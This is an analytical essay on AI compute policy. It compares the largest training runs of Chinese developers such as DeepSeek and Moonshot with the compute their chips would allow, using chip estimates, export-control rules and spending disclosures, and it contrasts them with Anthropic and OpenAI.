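# Whether Chinese AI developers will train models as large as their compute allows

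## Training runs, compute ceilings and the main Chinese developers

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write, reason and operate other software by training on enormous amounts of text and, increasingly, by practising tasks. Companies train these models on thousands of specialised chips that run for weeks or months. Other things equal, more computation in training produces a more capable model, so people forecasting how capable future Chinese models will be often start by estimating how many chips Chinese companies can make, buy, smuggle or rent. They then work out the largest training run those chips could carry out.

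Forecasters multiply a company's chips by time to estimate the most compute it could use to train one model. The company may use much less, because it could also use those chips to answer customers' questions, run experiments or train several smaller models. If companies usually use far less than the maximum, a good forecast of the maximum is a bad forecast of the compute a model will actually use. Anyone who relies on that forecast to judge export controls, or to estimate how many months separate Chinese developers from American ones, needs to know how much to reduce it.

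### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data, a simple rule gets close to the true figure:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

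Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that developers split text into. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses about two, one multiplication and one addition, to process the token. Calculating how to adjust each parameter then takes about four more.

The distinction between active and total parameters matters for Chinese models because most of the big ones are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion parameters in total (Kimi Team, *Kimi K2*, 2025). Most of them are in blocks called experts. Each layer has 384 experts, but only eight process any given token, so the model has about 32 billion active parameters. Moonshot pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens,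 which took about 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3 × 10^24, FLOP.

Using the total parameter count in the formula instead of the active parameters would give nearly 10^26, more than thirty times the correct figure. News coverage makes this mistake easy to make. Chang (2026) reported in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi had all released models with more than a trillion parameters, but estimating the compute used to train them requires the number of active parameters and the number of tokens.

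The formula leaves out post-training, which shapes a pretrained model for reasoning, tool use and conversation. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces what worked. For Kimi K2, Moonshot first generated a large set of demonstrations of tool use, then had the model practise in real and simulated environments. So 3 × 10^24 is a lower bound on the released model's training compute.

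A developer's compute ceiling is the largest training run it could complete in a stated time using all its available chips. For example, a company with 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training could perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. That speed per chip is about 40% of the rated speed of the Nvidia H800, the chip on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2. The company could complete the pretraining of Kimi K2 in less than nine days. Real fleets mix several kinds of chip, so it helps to convert them to a common unit such as the B300-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia B300.

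The company would use some of the other 91 days for experiments, since many smaller runs test designs and data before the final training run produces the released model. It would also use some for serving, or inference, which means running a trained model for its users. Serving skips the adjustment step, so it takes about two operations per active parameter per token, a third as many as training. But it continues for as long as people use the model. Once Kimi K2 has processed some 46 trillion tokens for its users, serving has taken as much arithmetic as pretraining did.

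Some companies may also need less compute than the leaders to reach the same capability. One reason is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is common in fast following, where a company reaches a capability some months after the leaders, at lower cost, by using what they have shown or released. Many Chinese developers also publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, subject to a licence. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that this has made Chinese models popular with developers around the world, while the closed American models bring in far more direct revenue. Revenue also affects the size of training runs, since it is one way to pay for them.

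### The companies and their chips

In the United States, the companies competing at the frontier are mostly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Chinese field is more crowded, and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of companies that produce competitive models, including a phone maker and a food-delivery service. It is useful here to group these developers by who funds them.

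The large platforms pay for AI with income from advertising, shopping and games. ByteDance owns TikTok, Alibaba sells goods and cloud computing, Tencent runs games and the messaging service WeChat, and Meituan delivers food. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0, released in June 2026, entirely on Chinese chips. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that 13 listed Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure this year, about twice as much as last year, and that revenue from their AI labs covers less than 8% of that spending. AI is starting to strain even the platforms' finances. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent now have negative cash flows.

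DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, by contrast, depend on income from their models, or on investors who expect that income to come. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University. DeepSeek began as a hedge fund's side project and took no outside money until May 2026, when it raised a little over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in 20 billion yuan of that, according to Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Platforms and model companies are not entirely separate, since Tencent also invested in DeepSeek.

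The number of companies matters because a compute ceiling applies to each developer separately. Ten companies with 10,000 chips each can't do a 100,000-chip training run unless somebody makes them share. According to a leaked transcript, Liang thinks China has far too many companies building the same thing and expects three or four serious competitors to remain in the end (The Low Down's English translation, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, 2026).

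US and Chinese rules both limit the chips that all of these companies can buy. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines for making them. In January 2026 Washington began to consider licences case by case for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the newest. Beijing, which wants its companies to stop relying on American hardware, then restricted imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report of some 600,000 H200s sitting in Hong Kong. Chinese firms also rent chips in data centres abroad. Under a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS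 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold for "significant" is low, equivalent to about 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments by using chips remotely.

Restricted chips get into China anyway. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate the amount at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware in *No Red Flags*. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* traces numerical patterns in the published weights of recent DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax models to Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chip that the US does not let these companies buy. The patterns show which hardware generated the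 models' initial weights. It is reasonable to infer that the same hardware also trained the models, but this has not been proven.

### Cannot, would rather not, or has other uses for the chips

People give three different reasons why the largest Chinese training run might be smaller than a count of chips suggests. They often give these reasons together, but the reasons lead to different forecasts.

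One is that Chinese developers already train the largest models they can. Liang reportedly told investors this in May 2026, though neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes of the meeting, which leaked in July. In Zhang's account of the minutes, Liang said that today's largest models have roughly 800 billion active parameters, while the most advanced Chinese ones have tens of billions, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train at the larger scale even if it spent all its new funding on computing power. A Chinese collection of his remarks, elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), which warns that its wording is approximate, also has him saying that DeepSeek's models are the size they are because of the resources it had, not because anyone there thought that size was sufficient.

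Taken literally, the remark about money is hard to reconcile with the formula. Training a model with 800 billion active parameters on as many tokens as Kimi K2 would take about 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP. According to the same minutes, DeepSeek has computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. If those are as fast as an H800, they could finish the training run in three and a half months. Liang was presumably also counting more data, the experiments before the run, the reinforcement learning after it, and the expense of serving such a large model. That is a reasonable meaning of "cannot afford", but it makes the remark partly about the other work the chips have to do.

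A company may be unable to train a larger model because it lacks chips or money. Most of the American debate is about chips, but Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, thinks financing will be "probably more decisive" in the long run, Stan reports.

Another possible answer is that Chinese developers could train larger models but have decided that other things matter more. Chan comes nearest to this view. He testified that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through factories, hospitals and government offices rather than to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across the board, and that the industry as a whole focuses on efficiency and adoption. But he attributes the push for efficiency to scarce chips and capital, "largely out of necessity". DeepSeek also talks of "restraint", which Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising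 philosophy revealed in leak*, describes as its core vision. This is weak evidence of a preference for smaller models, because the restraint consists of keeping prices low, giving models away and declining to chase consumer products. Liang himself held that larger models are better and that scaling has no visible ceiling. The clearest case of preference is Beijing's decision to hold back the H200s, though a company waiting for those chips is still unable to get them.

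No developer in any country puts all its chips into one final training run, because it also needs them to serve customers and run experiments. A Chinese company that spends a modest share of its compute on its largest model may therefore be doing what an American one would do. If so, the gap between ceiling and run has no specifically Chinese cause, and the forecaster was wrong to expect any developer to reach its ceiling. In *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Geopolitechs' summary of a panel discussion, Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, says that China's compute is stretched thin and goes mostly to delivering current projects. He says companies like OpenAI, by contrast, have plenty of chips left for exploring future designs. This is one executive's impression, without figures, but it suggests that scarcity affects how developers divide their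 compute as well as how much they have.

What happens if more chips arrive? Suppose a developer's stock doubles, and its ceiling with it.

| If the explanation is | Largest run before | Largest run after |
|---|---|---|
| Inability, for want of chips | Close to the ceiling | About doubles, still close to the ceiling |
| Preference | Well below the ceiling | Hardly changes, so its share of the ceiling halves |
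| Ordinary division | Well below the ceiling | About doubles, at the same share of the ceiling |

Growth alone therefore cannot show whether a developer had been unable to train a larger model or was dividing its compute among several uses as usual, because the training run doubles with the compute in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing how close the developer was to its compute ceiling beforehand. If the run does not grow, that does not prove the developer preferred a smaller model. A company that is short of money rather than chips will not train a larger model because more chips are on sale, and from outside it will look like a company that did not want to. The way to tell the difference is to see whether it trains a larger model after raising funds.

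DeepSeek is about the best test case available, since it got money and chips at nearly the same time. According to the minutes, most of its hardware had arrived within the previous two months. V4, its first model with more than a trillion parameters, came out in late April, too early to have made much use of either, so the next training run will be more informative. The November rule sets up the same test in reverse for any company that loses rented chips abroad. If the company was already training models as large as its compute allowed, its next model should be smaller. Otherwise, it can cut back on experiments or serving and train the model it had planned.

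## How far actual runs fall below what Chinese developers' chips would allow

Outsiders have to estimate a training run and the developer's compute ceiling separately to find out how close the two were. The run is easier to estimate because developers of open-weight models often publish active parameters and token counts, which are enough to calculate training compute. The ceiling depends on how many chips the company has, which outsiders rarely know to better than a factor of two. Comparing this year's models with this year's chips also makes the gap look several times larger than it probably was when developers trained those models.

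### From chips to a ceiling

The ceiling is a product of four numbers:

compute ceiling = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

A chip has several rated speeds, because it works faster on less precise numbers. Nvidia rates the B300 at 4.5 to 5 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, depending on the version, and at half that on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains a way to add up fleets of different chips, which divides each chip's rated 8-bit speed by that of the older H100, 1.979 × 10^15. On that measure, a B300 counts as about two and a half H100s.

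Utilisation is the fraction of its chips' rated speed that a training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and some work has to be redone after a failure. A common assumption is 30%.

DeepSeek published enough about one run to check this. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, or about 54 days. The model has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each chip therefore averaged 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second. That is only 17% of the H800's 8-bit rating, which is the same as the H100's. (The 10,000-chip example earlier used the 16-bit rating, which is why its 40% describes nearly the same speed.)

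So 30% may be generous, though developers have had two years to improve on V3's methods. DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which it says nobody had done before for such a large model. But larger models bring new problems. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes sudden jumps in the model's error during training, which recurred even after DeepSeek went back to an earlier checkpoint. One of DeepSeek's two remedies slowed training by about 20% while it was on, so DeepSeek used it only after a jump. If a developer achieves 17% instead of 30%, its ceiling falls by more than two-fifths.

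Developers choose how long to train. Ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, is a reasonable length for a large pretraining run. A company willing to train for 180 days can use up to twice as much compute on the same chips, but the model's design will be six months old by the time training ends.

### How many chips the developers have

Pilz and Khan's chip estimates from December 2026 are the most useful here because they cover individual developers. They estimate that ByteDance's AI division, Seed, has about 350,000 B300-equivalents at the end of 2026, with an 80% interval of 180,000 to 690,000, and that DeepSeek has about 35,000, with an interval of 20,000 to 64,000. The top five Chinese developers average 130,000 and the top five American ones average 1.37 million, more than ten times as many.

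The Chinese average doesn't show how unequal the companies are. Five developers with an average of 130,000 have 650,000 in total. If Seed is one of the five, it has more than half of that, and the other four average about 75,000.

Grunewald instead forecast how many chips China as a whole would acquire in 2026. The central figure is 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. Grunewald expected about 60% of them to be legally imported H200s and about 25% to be Ascends, the AI chips that Huawei designs. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends that manufacturers outside China had made illegally.

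The H200 part of this forecast now looks wrong. The 600,000 H200s that were reportedly in Hong Kong amount to about 240,000 B300-equivalents, more than all the legal imports Grunewald expected. If no H200s entered China and the rest of the forecast was right, the country acquired only about 130,000 B300-equivalents in 2026.

Five developers can have 650,000 because some of their chips are older and others are rented. Grunewald left out rented chips because the Chinese companies do not own them. Rented capacity could be very large. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Grunewald cites, ByteDance is the biggest customer of the American cloud company Oracle, and the two companies' largest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. If Seed can use that cluster, it would make up most of what Pilz and Khan attribute to Seed.

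Rented compute is also the hardest part to measure. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, Cassia King estimates that companies bought about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips from 2022 to 2025, and that about 9 million of these are commercially available to rent. An error of one percentage point in the Chinese share of this rental market would be about 90,000 H100-equivalents, or 36,000 B300-equivalents, which is roughly DeepSeek's whole estimated stock.

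Data centres inside China are not much easier to count. Published estimates of the country's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). The biggest tenant does not file annual reports with the US securities regulator, and several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. Everlyn and colleagues instead tracked individual buildings and counted more than 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. That total covers every kind of computing, so readers can infer little from it about how many AI chips the buildings hold or who owns them.

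American developers disclose more than Chinese ones. OpenAI, for example, has published its total computing capacity, measured in electrical power. It was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 a year later, which gives Epoch AI a firm starting point for an estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the wide range of estimates for China is a reason for Washington to make cloud companies check who their customers are.

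Estimates of the computing gap between the two countries also depend on what they include. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if Washington banned all chip exports and there was no smuggling. Pilz and Khan estimate a gap between leading developers that is about a third as large. The two results are compatible because a Chinese developer can also use chips bought in earlier years, smuggled in or rented abroad.

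### Ninety days on every chip

DeepSeek's ceiling is 35,000 chips × 5 × 10^15 operations a second × 0.3 × 7.8 million seconds, or about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Seed has ten times as many chips, so its ceiling is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

| Developer | B300-equivalents, end of 2026 | 90-day ceiling (FLOP) | Ceiling across the 80% interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 35,000 | 4.1 × 10^26 | 2.3 to 7.5 × 10^26 |
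| ByteDance Seed | 350,000 | 4.1 × 10^27 | 2.1 to 8.0 × 10^27 |
| Average of top five Chinese developers | 130,000 | 1.5 × 10^27 | |
| Average of top five US developers | 1,370,000 | 1.6 × 10^28 | |

The last column accounts only for uncertainty about the number of chips. At the utilisation DeepSeek achieved with V3, the column's central figure would be 2.4 × 10^26. A developer that trained in 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation would have a ceiling about two-thirds as high as the table shows.

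In a similar comparison, Grunewald estimated that 320,000 B300-equivalents could simultaneously train about six models at the scale of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is about 53,000 B300-equivalents per model, which would perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days. On these assumptions, DeepSeek could complete a run of that size in a little over four months, and Seed could do six at once.

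### What Chinese developers have trained

The largest Chinese runs with published details are far smaller than that.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
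| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | 15.5 to 50 trillion (assumed) | 1 to 3 × 10^25 |

The figures for the DeepSeek models and Kimi K2 are reliable. They come from the developers' technical reports, and anyone can check the parameter counts against the released weights. The token counts rest on the developers' word, but developers are unlikely to publish false ones, since other researchers use these reports to reproduce the work. The formula leaves out some of the computation a model uses to relate words in a long text to one another. This matters little for these models because DeepSeek, for instance, began training V4 on short passages and gradually lengthened them.

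Kimi K3's training compute is less certain because the number of tokens Moonshot used is unknown. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a study of how recent models are built, describes K3 as the largest open-weight release up to that point, with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Each token passes through 16 of its 896 experts. The range in the table covers token counts from the number Moonshot used for K2 to about one and a half times the number DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. If Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, training K3 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would make it the largest run in the table.

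The runs are growing. V4-Pro took about three times as much pretraining compute as V3, which came out 16 months earlier, and K3 took between three and ten times as much as K2 had a year before. But V4-Pro's pretraining compute is only about 2% of DeepSeek's ceiling at the end of 2026. Using all 35,000 of those B300-equivalents, DeepSeek could repeat V4-Pro's pretraining in just over two days.

DeepSeek did not have the chips in Pilz and Khan's estimate when it trained V4, so the fortyfold gap does not show that the company uses only one-fortieth of the compute it could. Uncertainty about the number of chips cannot explain the gap, which is still more than twentyfold at the bottom of their interval.

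### The chips DeepSeek had at the time

According to the leaked minutes, DeepSeek had hardware equal to about 20,000 H-series chips in May 2026, and most of it had only just arrived. So before the spring it had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000. DeepSeek must have done most of V4-Pro's pretraining by then, because post-training and testing had to follow before the release.

Ten thousand H800s equal about 4,000 B300-equivalents, roughly a ninth of Pilz and Khan's figure for the end of the year.

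| Chips available to DeepSeek | Utilisation | 90-day ceiling (FLOP) | V4-Pro's pretraining as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 B300-equivalents (end of 2026) | 30% | 4.1 × 10^26 | 2% |
| 20,000 H-series (May 2026) | 30% | 9.2 × 10^25 | 11% |
| 10,000 H-series (before the spring) | 30% | 4.6 × 10^25 | 21% |
| 10,000 H-series (before the spring) | 17%, as for V3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 36% |

If DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 chips, the share was higher. Adding V4-Flash, which DeepSeek pretrained for the same release, brings the last row to 46%. A company that also had to run experiments and answer its users' questions could hardly have used a much larger share for pretraining, which fits Liang's account.

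The weakest evidence here is the unconfirmed minutes, which also don't specify which H-series chips Liang meant. The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, belongs to the same series but has about a seventh of the H800's speed. If Liang meant H20s, V4-Pro would have needed every chip DeepSeek had for more than 90 days. The minutes could also understate how many Blackwell chips DeepSeek had. Patterns that Unemployment Labs found in recent DeepSeek weights suggest that the company already had some when it started training them. And if DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000 H-series chips in May, or about 8,000 B300-equivalents, it must have quadrupled its stock in seven months to reach Pilz and Khan's central estimate. A large fundraising makes that possible, but one of the two figures may be wrong.

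The same problem affects every developer whose stock of chips is growing quickly. A model released in the middle of a year reflects the chips its developer had the previous winter, so the largest training run its chips would allow at the end of 2026 is best compared with the models released in the first half of 2027. If a company's stock doubles every eight months and its models appear eight months after it commits chips to them, the usual comparison with the chips it holds at release makes the gap look twice as large as it was.

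### Why one run cannot use every chip

A ceiling that counts all of a developer's chips also assumes that they can all work on the same model, which they often can't.

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to adjust the parameters, and exchange the results before starting the next step. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million, which required at least 350,000 steps. Over 90 days, that is one step every 22 seconds. Fast cables carry the exchange within a building, but connections between distant sites are slower, and chips do no training while they wait for results. Google has trained large models across several data centres, but this takes special engineering and usually lowers utilisation.

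Chinese capacity is spread across many small facilities. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 1,000 facilities and over 60 operators, with an average of about 24 megawatts per facility. A developer that leases space in several of them and rents more abroad may have a large total capacity but no single site big enough for a very large run.

The chips also differ in speed and software. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* estimates that for serving, one B300 can do the work of three to five Ascends, close to Liang's estimate of four. At four to one, 16,000 Ascends would add about 4,000 B300-equivalents to a company's total. But Ascends need different software from Nvidia chips, and in a training run that mixed them, the faster chips would wait for the slower ones at every step unless engineers divided the work very carefully. It makes more sense to use the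 Ascends for serving and keep the Nvidia chips for training. How much this lowers the ceiling depends on how many Ascends a developer has, and they seem to be a minority of the chips at the leading companies. Blablová and Rahman found in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek all still rely mainly on Nvidia.

Whether a developer can use rented chips for a large training run depends on the contract. A company that rents a few hundred chips at a time from several clouds, to handle busy periods for its chatbot, could not combine them for training. But some Chinese developers have larger and longer contracts. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, where Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity for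 five to seven years. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s, which are almost as fast as B300s in 8-bit arithmetic. If those chips are all in one place, Tencent could use them for a 90-day run of about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 16 times the compute used to pretrain V4-Pro.

One rented cluster could therefore support a much larger training run than any in the table. Having chips spread across sites reduces the largest run a Chinese developer could train, perhaps by half or more for a company with many small sites, but it does not explain a fortyfold gap.

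Rented chips may not stay available, though. Under the November rule, data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February to get a licence. A 90-day run that began on New Year's Day would still have six weeks left at that deadline. Until it is clear who gets licences, a developer that rents most of its chips would be taking a risk by starting its largest run on them. An estimate of its stock at the end of 2026 may therefore overstate what it can use in the spring.

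### Training after pretraining

The figures for actual runs are too low because they cover only pretraining. This makes little difference for V3, since DeepSeek spent 119,000 chip-hours teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 on post-training, together less than 5% of the 2.788 million total. That total excludes earlier research and experiments, and presumably also the work of building the R1-series reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used to train V3.

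Post-training has since become much more elaborate. For V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, using reinforcement learning, then distilled the specialists into a single model. If all of this took as much compute as pretraining, V4-Pro would have taken about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, still only a twentieth of DeepSeek's ceiling at the end of 2026. But that total would be more than 40% of the 90-day ceiling for fewer than 10,000 H-series chips, or more than 70% at V3's utilisation.

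A developer can also put more compute into a model after releasing it. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving K3 more post-training, without changing its size. On *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial certification exams, the newer model scores 3.5 points higher. A table of pretraining runs would list both models as the same run, leaving out the extra compute used for K3.1 Pro.

### The developer with the most chips

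ByteDance is missing from the table of runs because it has not published the active parameter and token counts of its main Doubao models, which leaves a large gap in the evidence. If the Southeast Asian cluster has reached 250,000 B300-equivalents and Seed can use all of it, that cluster alone could supply up to about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. At that rate, it could pretrain Kimi K3 in less than a day, even at the top of the estimated range for K3's compute.

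The largest run in the table may not be the largest a Chinese company has done. Outsiders can measure only DeepSeek's and Moonshot's runs, and DeepSeek has about a tenth of Seed's chips. Seed is unlikely to have its whole cluster for training, since Doubao has 345 million monthly users to serve, according to Everlyn and colleagues. But a run that used a tenth of that cluster for 90 days would be about ten times as large as any in the table, and outsiders might not know about it. ByteDance reportedly plans a model with 10 trillion parameters.

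## How developers divide compute between final runs, experiments and customers

ByteDance and most of its competitors do not publish how they divide their chips. But two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, had to disclose their spending on research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Most of that spending went on work other than training the models they released, and the same was true at OpenAI.

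Final training runs, experiments and serving customers compete for the same chips. The experiments include running small trials, generating artificial training data and training models that the company never releases.

A shortage of chips affects the three uses differently. Researchers can put off an experiment for a week. A final run needs the same large block of chips for weeks or months, so the company has to reserve them in advance and decide the size of the run at that point. Customers won't wait, and many of them use the model at the same hours of the day, so the company needs enough chips for its busiest hour. Researchers can use some of these chips at night, but the company can't easily do a three-month training run on chips that are only free at night.

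### Spending at MiniMax, Zhipu and OpenAI

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) of the research group Epoch AI extended the group's earlier estimate for OpenAI to the two listed companies. They took each company's spending on research compute from its listing documents and separately estimated the cost of its final runs.

A company pays for training some months before it releases the model, so the analysis matched each spending period to the models released one quarter later. It compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models the company released in 2025, and Zhipu's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with its releases from October 2024 to September 2025.

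To turn training compute into money, they used this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (rated operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assumed H800 chips, a utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Kimi K2, which was not in their study, used 3 × 10^24 FLOP in pretraining. At 25% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that would take about 3.4 million chip-hours and cost $6.7 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu repeated their calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price and any undisclosed training compute.

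| Developer | Spending period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02. MiniMax did not publish enough to calculate the model's training compute, and Denain and Wu's estimate of the cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. When they leave out the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6 to 24%. That figure is too low because they could not remove the experiments behind Hailuo from the research total. Zhipu's share is probably too high because its research figure covers only the computing services it bought from others and leaves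 out its own hardware.

All three figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because their chips are busy most of the time, while chips used for experiments often sit idle between jobs or repeat work that failed.

With three companies and such wide margins, the study can't rank them. Denain and Wu expected developers behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final runs, because they can copy what works and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Zhipu doesn't. The figures can still test whether Chinese developers hold back on final runs. If MiniMax and Zhipu had preferred small models, final runs should have taken a smaller share of their research compute than of OpenAI's, but the share was at least as large. Their runs were small because their budgets were small. OpenAI spent 35 times as much on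 research compute as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Zhipu.

These shares can't be read as shares of a compute ceiling, because the study covers a year of spending and a ceiling covers 90 days. If Zhipu had spent its entire 12.3% on one 90-day run, that run would have used half of what its research chips could do in that time. Zhipu trained several models, so its largest run used less than half. The ceiling also includes the chips that were serving customers, so the largest run's share of the ceiling was lower still.

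ByteDance and Alibaba have far more chips than either company in the study, and other businesses to pay for them. The spending periods also ended in 2025, before reinforcement learning became as elaborate as it was for DeepSeek-V4. The study is therefore decent evidence of how model companies divided their compute a year or two ago, but weaker evidence of how ByteDance and Alibaba divide theirs now.

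### How far below its ceiling Anthropic trains

American developers usually keep their training compute secret, but in December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a rough figure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) published the company's record of pretraining results and disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. These include models that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that some took much less and that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

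Anthropic could have trained much larger models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025. At 30% utilisation, that much hardware could perform about 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have used about 2% of that, or two days of the whole fleet's time.

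This comparison has the same timing problem as the one for DeepSeek, because Anthropic trained some of its 2026 models in 2025, when it had fewer chips. Its chips also come from several makers and are in several places, which makes it hard to use them all for one run. About half were Amazon's Trainium2 chips on a single campus in Indiana. A run of 10^26 FLOP would have taken about 4% of what the chips on that campus could do in 90 days.

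Spending provides a check that does not depend on counting chips. At $2 an hour for an H100, 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $95 million in 8-bit arithmetic, or $140 million in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026, so a run of that size would have taken 3 to 5% of that quarter's compute spending. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that quarterly spending had reached nearly $10 billion by the third quarter.

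"Most" leaves room for larger runs, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out on the forum LessWrong. Nesov was replying to backslashN (2026), who noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes post-training. Nesov thinks Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded 10^26, and uses 3 × 10^26 as a possible figure for Fable 5.0. Even 3 × 10^26 would be only 6 to 10% of the 90-day ceiling at the end of 2025, depending on the arithmetic. McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so OpenAI and Google may use more compute for comparable models.

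DeepSeek's largest known run used a much larger share of its compute ceiling than most Claude models did. Based on the chips DeepSeek seems to have had at the time, pretraining V4-Pro took 21 to 36% of its ceiling, not counting post-training. A forecaster who expected developers to come close to their ceilings would have overestimated DeepSeek's run by a factor of three to five, and most Claude models by a factor of 25 or more. The gap between ceiling and run is therefore not unique to China. DeepSeek had fewer chips than Anthropic and put a larger share of them into its largest run, which makes sense if a competitive model requires some minimum amount of compute and a company with less compute has to use a larger share to reach it.

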